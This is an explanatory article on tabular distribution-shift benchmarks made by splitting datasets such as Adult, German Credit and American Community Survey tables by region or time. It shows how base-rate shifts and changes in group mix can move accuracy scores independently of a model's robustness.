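# Distribution-shift benchmarks made by splitting tabular datasets by place or time, and the base-rate shifts they introduce

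## What is a shift partition, and why split a table by place or time?

A distribution-shift benchmark tests how well a predictive model works on data that differ from the data used to build it. Many of these benchmarks use tables in which each row describes one person or case. Most columns hold facts about the case (the features), and one holds the outcome to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. A classifier is a rule that a computer fits to past rows and then applies to new ones. Lenders and hospitals use classifiers, and the new rows often come from a different place or a later year.

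To find out how much this matters, researchers usually divide a table they already have, for example by state, instead of collecting new data in the new place. They fit the model on rows from some states, then test it on unseen rows from those states and on rows from the others. The rows from the other states, which are used only for testing, form the shift partition. This method costs little, but dividing the table also changes who is in the data and how often the outcome occurs. Either change can move a score even if the model works as well as before.

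### A split on ten loans

Ten invented loans from two regions are enough to show the procedure.

| Loan | Region | Income | Borrower's age | Outcome | Role in the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | High | 25 or over | Repaid | Fitting |
| 2 | North | Low | 25 or over | Repaid | Fitting |
| 3 | North | Low | Under 25 | Defaulted | Fitting |
| 4 | North | High | 25 or over | Repaid | ID test |
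| 5 | North | Low | Under 25 | Repaid | ID test |
| 6 | North | Low | 25 or over | Defaulted | ID test |
| 7 | South | High | Under 25 | Repaid | Shift partition |
| 8 | South | Low | 25 or over | Repaid | Shift partition |
| 9 | South | Low | Under 25 | Defaulted | Shift partition |
| 10 | South | Low | 25 or over | Defaulted | Shift partition |

The researcher first chooses a splitting attribute, the column whose values decide where each record goes. Here the researcher splits by region and holds out South, which makes loans 7 to 10 the shift partition and loans 1 to 6 the training partition. A model tends to perform better on the rows used to fit it than on new rows, so the researcher also sets aside loans 4 to 6 as the in-distribution (ID) test set and fits the model on loans 1 to 3.

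With only three loans to fit, suppose the method uses a crude rule that predicts repayment when more than half of the fitted loans at the same income level were repaid. The one high-income borrower repaid, but only one of the two low-income borrowers did, so the rule predicts repayment for high incomes and default for low ones. In the ID test set, it classifies loans 4 and 6 correctly and loan 5 wrongly, so its ID accuracy is 67%. In the shift partition, it misclassifies only loan 8, so its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is 75%. The accuracy gap is OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy for the same fitted model, which is +8 percentage points here.

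Real splits follow the same steps with more rows. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a table on whether Americans vote, taken from the collection of ready-made splits in Gardner, Popović and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The shift partition contains the 23,103 records from Southern states. The records from other regions are divided into 37,548 for fitting, 4,693 for validation and 4,694 for the ID test.

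In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) divided mortgage applications by state, census records by country of birth, and a bank's marketing records by month of contact. They split each training partition into five parts, trained a model on four, and tested it on both the remaining part (the ID test set) and the shift partition. They did this five times, using a different part as the ID test set each time, and averaged the results.

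Choosing which column to split on and choosing which of its values to hold out are separate decisions. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made by re-splitting recordings of road traffic, defines them as two functions. The first maps each record to a characteristic, and the second uses that characteristic to assign the record to the "seen" or "unseen" part. A researcher can replace either function without changing the other. With the ten loans, one could keep region as the column and hold out the North, or switch to age and hold out the under-25s, and each choice would give a different test from the same table.

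### Why not divide at random?

The usual alternative is to shuffle all ten loans and draw four for testing. Both parts then come from the same pool, in which six of ten borrowers repaid, so their repayment rates differ only by chance. Chance differences are often large in a table this small, and 115 of the 210 possible draws put two or fewer repaid loans in the test set. With ten thousand loans in each part, the two repayment rates would seldom differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If southerners really do repay less often, adding loans to a split by region would not remove the difference, though it would allow a more precise estimate of it.

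A random split therefore makes a good control. Navarro and colleagues randomly split about 45,000 traffic scenes, and one measure of their models' distance error was on average 0.4% higher on the unseen part. When they instead held out the scenes with the most background traffic and masked that traffic, the error was about 20% higher.

The right split depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a large benchmark of tabular tasks, gives the example of two people using the same card transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split matches her task, and a split by time would make the models look too weak. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to fit on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would overstate the performance of any model that exploits clues from the same period as the test cases. Similarly,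 a lender with offices only in the North who plans to open in the South wants the score on loans 7 to 10. A lender worried about the future would naturally split by date. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this by month for loans that LendingClub issued between June 2007 and December 2018.

Re-splitting also has a practical advantage over adding a second dataset, since both parts share the same columns and were mostly collected and coded the same way. Navarro and colleagues' claim that the induced shift is the only variation seems too strong for most tables, because two regional offices may record income differently and a survey may change its questions between years. Even with perfect record-keeping, the South and the North differ in many ways at once, and the split alone cannot separate those differences.

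Researchers who build clinical prediction models have tested them across time and place for decades. Justice and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, distinguished reproducibility, meaning accurate predictions for new patients from the same population, from transportability, meaning accurate predictions for patients from a different but plausibly related one. They observed that prognostic systems often generalise only within one historical period or one location. Altman and Royston (2000) wrote that validating a model generally means establishing that it works for patients other than those who supplied the data. Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, define two standard ways to do this. Temporal validation uses later patients at the same hospitals, and geographic validation uses patients at other hospitals.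 *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* calls testing on a random part of the original patients methodologically weak, because that part differs from the rest in time and place only by chance. Some studies now use both random and temporal splits. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, divides the same 7,773 treatment cycles once at random and once by date, with 6,166 cycles from 2019–2022 for fitting and 1,607 later ones for testing. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against most splits by time or place while a model is still under development, because they waste data and tempt researchers to keep trying splits until they get a result they like. They prefer to fit the final model to all the data and check it by leaving out each region in turn.

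### What differs between the two parts

The base rate is the share of records with the positive outcome, here repayment. It is 67% in the North (four of six) and 50% in the South (two of four). A difference in base rate between partitions is a base-rate shift.

The mix of people differs too. Fairness studies compare how a model treats a protected group, one that law or policy shields from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or age, with how it treats everyone else. If borrowers under 25 are the protected group, they account for a third of the northern loans and half of the southern ones. In the North, half of the under-25s repaid, compared with three quarters of older borrowers, while in the South half of each group repaid. The group mix and the repayment gap therefore differ between the regions before any model has made a prediction, which affects any fairness comparison.

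The majority-class predictor ignores the features and always predicts the most common outcome in the training partition, which for the ten loans is repayment. It scores 67% on the ID test set and 50% on the shift partition, a fall of 17 points, whereas the income rule gained 8. The income rule's true positive rate, the share of repaid loans it classifies correctly, is 50% in both places, and its true negative rate, the same share for defaulted loans, is 100% in both. Only the proportions of repaid and defaulted loans have changed, so the accuracy changes don't show that one rule is more robust than the other.

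Other things can change along with the proportions, and the literature distinguishes several kinds of shift by what changes. Here x denotes the features, y the outcome, and P(y|x) the chance of the outcome among records with given features. The rule uses only income, so x can stand for income alone. Changing only loan 10 can produce each kind of shift.

In the table as printed, loan 10 is a low-income default. In each region, half of the borrowers who repaid have high incomes, and none of those who defaulted do. This is label shift, because the base rate differs between the regions while P(x|y), the distribution of features among positives and among negatives, stays the same.

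Suppose instead that loan 10 went to a high-income borrower who repaid. Half of southern borrowers now have high incomes, compared with a third in the North. In both regions, every high-income borrower repaid and half of the low-income borrowers did. This is covariate shift, where P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The base rate also rises, to 75% in the South, because the South has a larger share of high-income borrowers, who are more likely to repay.

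Finally, suppose loan 10 went to a high-income borrower who defaulted. Every high-income borrower in the North repaid, but now only half of those in the South did. P(y|x) therefore differs between the two regions, which is called conditional shift.

| Loan 10 | Kind of shift | Southern base rate | Accuracy of income rule in the South | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
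| Low income, defaulted (as printed) | Label | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| High income, repaid | Covariate | 75% | 75% | 67% | 100% |
| High income, defaulted | Conditional | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The base rate is 50% in both the first and last rows, but the rule has become worse at recognising defaults only in the last row. The base rates alone are therefore not enough to tell these two cases apart.

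The categories also overlap. In the printed table, the chance that a low-income borrower repays drops from a half in the North to a third in the South, so this label shift is also a conditional shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses a narrower category, "concept shift", which, for problems where the features cause the outcome, requires P(y|x) to change while P(x) stays the same. The paper treats place and time as possible causes of shift rather than kinds of shift, so knowing that a benchmark was split by region is not enough to identify which kind it contains.

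### Counting a difference and explaining it

A base-rate shift is a change in the share of positive outcomes, so anyone with the outcomes can measure it. Label shift is the assumption that only this share changed, and that the cases within each class look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example where this assumption is reasonable. A model trained on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia, suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients in January. Pneumonia causes what appears on the X-ray, so an outbreak may bring more cases without changing what a case looks like. If so, a fixed model keeps its true positive and true negative rates, because its predictions depend on the disease only through the image.

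Label shift is harder to argue for with loans. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call it prior probability shift, confine it to problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes lending the other way round, with the borrower's behaviour determining the outcome. Its example of concept shift is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which the same kind of applicant may carry a different risk. Concept shift of this kind could easily explain a lower repayment rate in the South.

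Researchers do not always distinguish label shift from base-rate shift. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* describes a table of home-equity loans as having label shift because the outcome's distribution differs between the parts, but this difference establishes only a base-rate shift. Gardner and colleagues use the term in the same way and admit in a footnote that this is a slight abuse. Synonyms add to the confusion. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, found label shift called "target shift", "global drift" and "class-prior change", among other names.

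Data can only partly settle what caused a change in the outcome rate. When researchers estimate the rate in a new population, the new records lack outcomes, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot then distinguish label shift from covariate shift. A benchmark includes the outcomes for both parts, so a researcher can compare the features of repayers in each, but the cause may still be unclear. Austin and colleagues studied 14,857 heart-failure patients at 90 hospitals in Ontario over two periods. For a patient with the same reference characteristics, the risk of death within a year ranged from about 17% to 29% across the middle 95% of hospitals, and the adjusted odds of death were 11% lower in the later period. The effects of individual predictors, such as age and blood pressure, barely varied. Label shift would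 produce this pattern, because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor and leaves the predictors' effects unchanged, but so would better care that lowered every patient's odds by the same factor.

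## How do group sizes and outcome rates change when familiar datasets are split?

Singh and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, split seven datasets and reported the group sizes and outcome rates for each split. Testing under changed conditions was only one part of their study, which compared types of classifier on accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness. They also used an eighth dataset, on heart disease, but considered its 297 usable records too few to split.

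Singh and colleagues split seven tables, including Adult and German Credit, which the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists among the three most used in fairness research. Adult consists of US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The other five cover US mortgage applications, household poverty in Mexico, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, ownership of bank accounts in four East African countries, and medical spending in the US.

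### What the study did

Singh and colleagues tested four types of classifier: logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features; random forests, which average many decision trees; gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain; and multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks. For each of the five rotations of the ID test set, they fitted each type once to the original data and once after a correction called reweighing. They scored each of the resulting 40 models per table on its ID test set and on the whole shift partition.

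Reweighing is meant to reduce unfairness by weighting each training record based only on its group and outcome. A record gets a weight above 1 if that combination is rarer than it would be if both groups had the same outcome rate, and below 1 if it is more common. In the African data, the weight is about 1.3 for a woman with a bank account and about 0.75 for a man with one. The weights leave the overall outcome rate in the training partition unchanged, so reweighing does not correct for a base-rate shift. The reweighed models tended to be slightly less accurate in both partitions, and the neural networks often lost the most accuracy.

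Besides accuracy, the study measured balanced accuracy (its printed formula differs from the usual one), the ratio of favourable predictions between groups, the quality of explanations, and how small a change to a record could flip its prediction. No type of model did best on every measure. Gradient boosting had the highest accuracy on seven of the eight tables but was typically among the worst on balanced accuracy. If the plotted scores follow the usual formula, we would expect this from a model that tends to predict the more common outcome.

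### Who is in each part

The training partition in this table includes the records that served in turn as the ID test set.

| Dataset | Splitting attribute and part held out | Training records | Shift records | Protected group | Share in training | Share in shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | State: 11 in the Northeast | 929,825 | 189,806 | Black applicants | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Mexican poverty | Urban or rural: rural | 44,672 | 25,633 | Young families | 53.2% | 52.5% |
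| Adult | Country of birth: outside the US | 41,292 | 3,930 | Non-white people | 12.0% | 35.0% |
| Bank Marketing | Month of last contact: September to December | 25,698 | 4,790 | Under 25 | 3% | 2% |
| African bank accounts | Country: Uganda | 21,423 | 2,101 | Women | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| Medical spending | Survey cohort: begun in 2015 | 8,136 | 8,737 | Non-white people | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| German Credit | Foreign worker: recorded as "no" | 963 | 37 | Recorded as women | 31.5% | 18.9% |

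The largest shift partition has about 5,000 times as many records as the smallest. Even a large partition can contain few members of the protected group. For example, only about 96 of the 4,790 shift records in Bank Marketing are for people under 25.

The group mix changes most in Adult, where the non-white share nearly triples. This can change overall accuracy even if accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose a model classified 84% of white people and 90% of non-white people correctly in both partitions. Its overall accuracy would rise from 84.7% to 86.1% among people born abroad, only because a larger share of them are non-white. In the mortgage, Mexican and Bank Marketing splits, the protected group's share changes by about one percentage point or less, so the same effect would be tiny.

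Data cleaning choices also affected some of these numbers. Singh and colleagues dropped every record with a missing value, which removed 7% of Adult and 26% of Bank Marketing. If the bank's records were less complete in some months than in others, dropping the incomplete ones also changed the balance between the two partitions. For mortgages, they kept only non-Hispanic White and non-Hispanic Black applicants, so the 6.2% and 7.3% are shares of those two groups combined, not of all applicants.

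### How often the outcome occurs

The majority-class predictor's accuracy follows from the base rates. It predicts approval for mortgages, good credit for the German borrowers, and "no" for the other five datasets.

| Dataset | Positive outcome | Base rate, training | Base rate, shift | Majority-class accuracy, training | Majority-class accuracy, shift | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
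| Bank Marketing | Subscribed to a term deposit | 11.33% | 19.79% | 88.67% | 80.21% | −8.5 |
| Mexican poverty | Household is poor | 34.9% | 36.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | −1.7 |
| Medical spending | High spending in the second year | 9% | 10% | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| US mortgages | Approved | 93.6% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | +0.2 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 25.3% | 19.3% | 74.7% | 80.7% | +6.0 |
| African bank accounts | Owns an account | 14.6% | 8.6% | 85.4% | 91.4% | +6.0 |
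| German Credit | Good credit | 69.26% | 89.19% | 69.26% | 89.19% | +19.9 |

The majority-class predictor is more accurate on the shift partition in four of the seven splits, which affects how to interpret the study's general finding that accuracy tended to fall under shift. For example, a model that scored 85% on both parts of Adult would have an accuracy gap of zero, even though its lead over the majority-class predictor would shrink from 10.3 points to 4.3 under shift.

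Equal changes in percentage points can also be very different relative changes. The share of high earners in Adult and the share of account holders in the African data both fall by six points, but the relative drop is about a quarter in Adult and two fifths in the African data. In Bank Marketing, the share of subscribers rises by three quarters in relative terms.

Base rates depend partly on how the dataset was built. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes Adult's $50,000 income threshold as arbitrary and high, and notes that accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to it. A different threshold would change the base rate in both partitions, and probably the difference between the two rates.

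The small difference in Mexico is surprising. *Rural poverty in Mexico* (Villagómez Ornelas, 2019) gives official 2016 poverty rates of 58.2% for rural people and 39.2% for urban people, a difference of 19 points, compared with 1.7 in the split. The figures are not directly comparable, because the official rates count people and the split counts households. Officially, a person is poor only if their income is below a set line and they also lack something such as adequate housing or access to health services. By income alone, the difference is still 12 points, with 59.7% of rural people and 47.8% of urban people below the line.

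The sample may partly explain why the urban and rural poverty rates are so close. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, took the table from Mexico's 2016 household survey, and 64% of the households in it are urban. According to Villagómez Ornelas, around 80% of the population lives in urban areas. The table may include extra rural households or draw the urban boundary differently, though neither would explain the close poverty rates by itself. The split probably understates the base-rate shift that a social programme would face if it applied a model from Mexican cities to the countryside. Noriega-Campero and colleagues split the table at random, not by place, and compared errors between urban and rural families.

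### Can the base rate explain the falls in accuracy?

Singh and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10–15% for some models and datasets, and they name the Mexican, African and Bank Marketing tables. They present the scores only as line charts, and do not specify which models lost this much on which table, or whether they mean percentage points or a percentage of the original score. The base rates still allow a rough check. The calculations below treat the falls as percentage points unless otherwise noted.

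For Bank Marketing, the changed base rate could explain much of the fall. The majority-class predictor loses 8.5 points because it misses every subscriber and the shift partition has a higher proportion of them. No model whose true positive and true negative rates stay the same could lose more than this from the base rate alone. A model that recognises some subscribers would lose less, since it gets some of the additional ones right. The base rate could therefore account for at most 85% of a 10-point fall and 57% of a 15-point fall. If the reported falls are percentages of the original score, the majority-class predictor loses 9.5%, which is nearly all of a 10% fall.

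For Mexico, by contrast, the same reasoning implies that the changed base rate could lower a model's score by at most 1.7 points. If the score fell by 10 points, more than eight must have come from higher error rates on poor households, on other households, or on both. Two differences between urban and rural areas could plausibly explain this. Villagómez Ornelas reports that 53.1% of rural people lacked basic services in their homes in 2016, compared with 9.1% of urban people. Lacking these services may be a strong sign of poverty in a city but is ordinary in the countryside, so a model fitted only to urban households could easily label too many rural ones as poor. Mexico also sets different official income lines for urban and rural places, so the label may not mean quite the same thing in the two partitions. Singh and colleagues did not test either explanation.

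In the African data, the base rate moves in the wrong direction to explain a fall in accuracy. Account holders are rarer in Uganda, so the majority-class predictor gains six points, and a model that is better at recognising people without accounts than people with them should also gain. A fall of 10 to 15 points would therefore be a real loss of performance. If a model scored 85% in the other three countries, about the same as the majority-class predictor, such a fall would leave it at 70–75% in Uganda, where predicting that nobody has an account scores 91.4%. The model would misclassify between 525 and 630 of the 2,101 Ugandans. Only about 181 of the Ugandans have accounts, so even if the model missed all of those, it would also have to predict accounts for at least 340 people who have none.

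Some of the loss might come from how the researchers prepared the data. Singh and colleagues do not state whether they removed the splitting attribute from the features before fitting. If they kept it, every household in the Mexican training partition had the same value in the "urban" column, and every household in the shift partition had a value absent from training. A decision tree cannot use a column that never varies, so the two tree-based methods would ignore it. A neural network starts with random weights, and training would not correct the weight on a constant column, so the new value could disturb its predictions arbitrarily. This would fit the finding that gradient boosting held up better than the other models, though random forests should then have been protected too. The published results are not enough to test this explanation.

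Gradient boosting's accuracy typically changed much less than that of the other models, and Singh and colleagues describe it as quite robust to distribution shift. They may be right, but a steady score is weak evidence of robustness on Adult, the African data and German Credit, where the base rate helps a model that tends to predict the more common outcome. Bank Marketing would be a better test because such a model should lose several points of accuracy there, but Singh and colleagues give no separate figure for gradient boosting on that table.

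### The 37 borrowers in the German split

The largest base-rate shift occurs in the smallest partition. Of the 37 German borrowers held out for testing, 33 had good credit and four had bad credit. Each person accounts for 2.7 points of accuracy, so misclassifying two more of them lowers accuracy by more than the entire base-rate effect in the Mexican, medical or mortgage data.

The difference in outcome rate is probably not just chance. If you drew 37 borrowers at random from the full thousand, only about one draw in 200 would contain four or fewer with bad credit. The size of the difference is much less certain. For borrowers like these, a 95% confidence interval for the share with good credit runs from about 75% to 96%, compared with 69% in the training partition, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points.

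Comparisons between the sexes are even less reliable. The study's percentages imply 30 men and seven women, so changing one woman's outcome would shift the women's rate of good credit by 14 percentage points. Five of the seven women had good credit, which gives a 95% interval for that rate of 36% to 92%.

The study's standard errors do not capture the uncertainty from testing on so few borrowers. Singh and colleagues calculated them from the five rotations of the ID test set. Each rotation tests the model on different people from the training partition, which accounts for part of the variation in those scores, but all five models are tested on the same 37 borrowers in the shift partition. If the models made identical predictions there, the standard error would be zero. Yet if a model is correct about 89% of the time, its score on a fresh sample of 37 would typically differ from that by about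 5 percentage points. The same flaw affects the other splits, but it matters much less with 189,806 mortgage applications.

The labels are also reversed. Singh and colleagues describe their training partition as 963 foreign workers and their shift partition as 37 people who were not. They follow the code table on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) page, which lists the first code for "foreign worker" as yes and the second as no. If that table were right, more than 96% of the borrowers at a regional German bank in the 1970s would have been foreign workers.

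The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version of the data in 2019. Its UCI Machine Learning Repository page, *South German Credit* (2019), reports "severe errors in the coding information" in the older file, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that its foreign-worker coding is reversed. *German Credit Series* (Binder, Pfisterer and Lang, 2020), a tutorial that uses the corrected data, lists 963 people who were not foreign workers and 37 who were. The 37 people in the shift partition are therefore the foreign workers.

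Correcting the labels changes no accuracy score, because the same records remain in each partition, but it reverses which group was used for training and which for testing. Singh and colleagues actually trained their models on people who were not foreign workers and tested them on people who were, which is arguably the more useful test for a lender worried about discrimination. The original labels also make it appear that foreign workers had the worse repayment record, when 89% of them had good credit compared with 69% of the others.

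The other recorded features do not seem to account for this difference. Across all 1,000 borrowers, the odds of bad credit are 3.7 times as high for people who were not foreign workers. Binder and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a random 800 borrowers, and their coefficient implies a ratio of about 3.9 with the other features held fixed. This estimate is weak evidence because it relies on at most four bad loans among foreign workers. A model fitted only to the training partition cannot estimate this difference, because that partition contains no foreign workers. If the effect is real, how the bank chose its borrowers may help explain it. The table includes only people who received loans, and a bank that was stricter with foreign applicants would have lent to the safest of them. Checking this would require data on the rejected applicants, which the table lacks.

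The 20-point difference also depends on how the original researchers drew their sample. They deliberately included a much larger share of bad loans than the bank normally had. Suppose they were ten times as likely to include a bad loan as a good one, in both groups. The estimated good-credit rates among the bank's actual borrowers would then be about 96% and 99%. The ratio between the two groups' odds would be the same, but the difference in base rate and the majority-class predictor's gain would each be three points instead of 20.

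The sex column has an error that nobody can correct, because the original file combines sex with marital status and uses one code for both single men and women who are or have been married. The older documentation describes everyone with this code as female. Binder and colleagues count 310 people with it, exactly the number of women implied by the percentages Singh and colleagues give for their two partitions. The corrected data also contain 92 single women under a code that the older documentation reserves for married or widowed men. Singh and colleagues therefore appear to have counted at least 92 women as men and an unknown number of single men as women. The seven people counted as women in the shift partition could include several men, and some of the 30 counted as men could be women.

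## What does a split by state, region or country change?

Several things usually differ at once between one place and another, including the mix of jobs, the population and the pay for the same work. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that most real distribution shifts combine several kinds of shift.

Much of the evidence comes from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned the survey's public records into five prediction tasks. Each task has 255 tables, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task is to predict whether a person over 16 with some paid work earned more than $50,000 in a year.

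### Three ways to arrange the places

The simplest design is to hold out one region and train on all the others. Singh and colleagues' mortgage split and the voting task in Gardner and colleagues' collection both do this. The design suits a lender that already works in most of the country and plans to expand into the rest. Because the training data cover many states, the model is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. But the test gives only one comparison, and holding out a different region might give a different result.

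A researcher can also train on one state and test on another, as when an agency borrows its neighbour's model. It helps to run this test in both directions. If only the base rate differs, a model that recognises low earners better than high earners will seem to get worse when it moves from Arkansas to Connecticut, which has more high earners, and a similar model trained in Connecticut will seem to improve in Arkansas. If the features relate to income differently in the two states, each transferred model will probably do worse than a local one. Checking this requires a target-trained reference, a model trained and tested on records from the shift partition.

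The third design trains a model on one state and tests it on each of the others separately. Because the model stays fixed, any difference among the scores comes from the test states or from chance, and the researcher can compare the scores with the states' base rates. However, all the scores depend on the same training state. Training on each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in turn gives 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs of training and test locations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) covers all 2,550 pairs for each of three survey tasks and attributes the shifts between places mainly to changes in P(y|x).

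A split by place can easily change the year too. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a model of commuting times on California data from 2014 and applied it to 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. They also applied it to California data from 2018, where only the year had changed, which let them separate the effect of place from that of the year. They compared how much each feature contributed to the predictions, and this pattern changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico. Place therefore seems to have mattered more than the four years.

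People building a model for the whole country can choose where to collect the training data, so they need to compare training sets from different places. In *Predicting data value before collection* (2025), random forests trained on a single state predicted incomes across the US poorly. An equal mix of five states did better, and a mix chosen by the paper's method did best. The models predicted the logarithm of income, not whether it exceeded $50,000, so that threshold cannot explain the poor results, but differences in average income between states might.

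### How a fixed income threshold moves the base rate

Ding and colleagues chose an income threshold of $50,000 so that their table could replace Adult, which uses the same threshold. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) reports the ratio of people above and below the threshold in each state's table. The base rates here are calculated from those ratios.

| State | Records | Earning above $50,000 | White share |
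|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 19,872 | 49.5% | 81.9% |
| Colorado | 32,264 | 44.2% | 88.0% |
| California | 197,193 | 43.9% | 61.4% |
| Hawaii | 7,624 | 41.8% | 27.4% |
| Alaska | 3,417 | 41.7% | 60.4% |
| Georgia | 51,032 | 37.5% | 68.4% |
| Arizona | 34,178 | 36.4% | 79.7% |
| Alabama | 22,798 | 33.2% | 76.0% |
| Arkansas | 14,104 | 28.2% | 83.4% |

A majority-class predictor, which always predicts the lower income, scores 71.8% in Arkansas and 50.5% in Connecticut. That 21-point difference is larger than the difference in any of Singh and colleagues' seven splits.

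Different pay for the same work can produce a difference this large. Suppose a job pays between $40,000 and $56,000 in Arkansas, with workers spread evenly over that range, and 15% more in Connecticut. About 38% of these workers would earn more than $50,000 in Arkansas, compared with 78% in Connecticut. The income task has no column for the state of residence, so a model gives two workers with the same features the same prediction wherever they live. This is a conditional shift, because workers with the same features have a different chance of earning more than $50,000 in each state. It is not label shift, because the extra high earners in Connecticut have the features of middle earners elsewhere, which changes the distribution of features within the positive class. Connecticut may also have more people in well-paid jobs, which would be a covariate shift.

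A 15% difference in pay moves many people across a threshold near the middle of the income distribution, but few across one near the top. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes. In Ding and colleagues' national table for 2018, about 37% of people earned more than that. The threshold is also not adjusted for prices, so two people just above it can have quite different standards of living. Ding and colleagues' software lets users change the threshold. Setting it at each state's median would bring every base rate close to 50%, but the task would then be to predict who earns more than most people in their own state.

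Place does not always have such a large effect. In Singh and colleagues' mortgage split, the approval rates in the two partitions differ by only 0.2 points. One likely reason is that lenders weigh a loan against the applicant's income rather than applying one dollar threshold in every state. Pooling states may also hide differences between them. The base rates of Arkansas and Connecticut differ by 21 points, but holding out both states together would give a shift partition with a base rate of about 41%, close to Alaska's.

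The mix of people and the number of records also vary. According to *FairFed* (2021), the white share of the 2018 income data ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont, so comparisons between racial groups can change from state to state. If a researcher set aside a fifth of Alaska's 3,417 records for testing, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in California with the same split. Some of the variation in scores among small states is therefore noise.

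### Results when models cross state lines

Ding and colleagues trained gradient boosting models, each on a single state's 2018 income data, then tested each model on unseen records from its own state and from 49 others. Accuracy varied substantially between test states and could rise or fall, which they call unpredictable. They plot the state scores but don't tabulate them. On the national data, they report accuracy of 63.1% for the majority-class predictor, 77.1% for logistic regression and 79.7% for gradient boosting.

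Some of this variation should be predictable from base rates. In another experiment on the national data, gradient boosting had an accuracy of 80.8% and correctly identified 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black high earners. These figures imply that it classified roughly nine in ten low earners correctly, so it should tend to score higher in states with few high earners. Plotting each score against the state's base rate would show how much of the variation base rates don't explain.

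They also compared one national model, which was 81.7% accurate, with a separate model for each state, which together reached 82.8%. The gain may arise because people with the same features have different chances of a high income in different states, and a national model without a state column must average over those differences. But each model consisted of only five small decision trees, so some of the 1.1-point gain may come from the state models' combined ability to fit more complicated patterns.

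In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) moved models from Arizona to Massachusetts, from Massachusetts to Michigan, and from Michigan to Arizona. For the first transfer, they trained on 26,621 Arizona records, chose settings using another 6,656, and tested on all 40,114 Massachusetts records. They started with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It predicts new records from a set of labelled examples without further fitting.

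Their main score is mean group accuracy rather than ordinary accuracy. They divide the test records into four groups by sex and income label and average the four accuracies with equal weight. They do the same with race and income label, then average the two results. A fixed model therefore keeps the same score if only the share of high earners changes. The table gives this score for TabPFN.

| Transfer | Trained and tested in the first state | Trained in the first state, tested in the second | Trained and tested in the second state |
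|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 83.0% | 79.7% | 77.7% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 77.7% | 76.8% | 78.2% |

The within-state models were trained on slightly fewer records than the transferred ones, so the accuracy gaps do not compare exactly the same fitted model. The gaps still depend heavily on whether a transferred model is compared with its accuracy at home or with a local model. The Arizona model was almost as accurate in Massachusetts as in Arizona, but a model trained in Massachusetts scored five points higher there, so the small drop alone could give a misleading impression of robustness.

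The Massachusetts model, by contrast, scored 3.3 points lower in Michigan than in Massachusetts, but still two points higher than Michigan's own model. This is probably because pay is higher in Massachusetts. A model trained where high earners are common predicts a high income more readily, so in Michigan it should correctly identify more high earners and misclassify more low earners. The score gives both kinds of error equal weight, even if there are more low earners. Michigan's own model might well have scored higher on ordinary accuracy. Equal weighting removes the direct effect of the test state's base rate, but the training state's base rate still affects which outcome the model tends to predict.

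Results from DistPFN, another method in the study, support this explanation. DistPFN adjusts TabPFN's probabilities using its average prediction in the new state, without using any outcomes from there. It raised accuracy in the worst group from 61.6% to 65.2% on the transfer from Arizona to Massachusetts, but slightly lowered it on the other two transfers. A changed base rate therefore seems to explain only part of the Arizona model's difficulty, since a model trained in Massachusetts reached 77.0% there.

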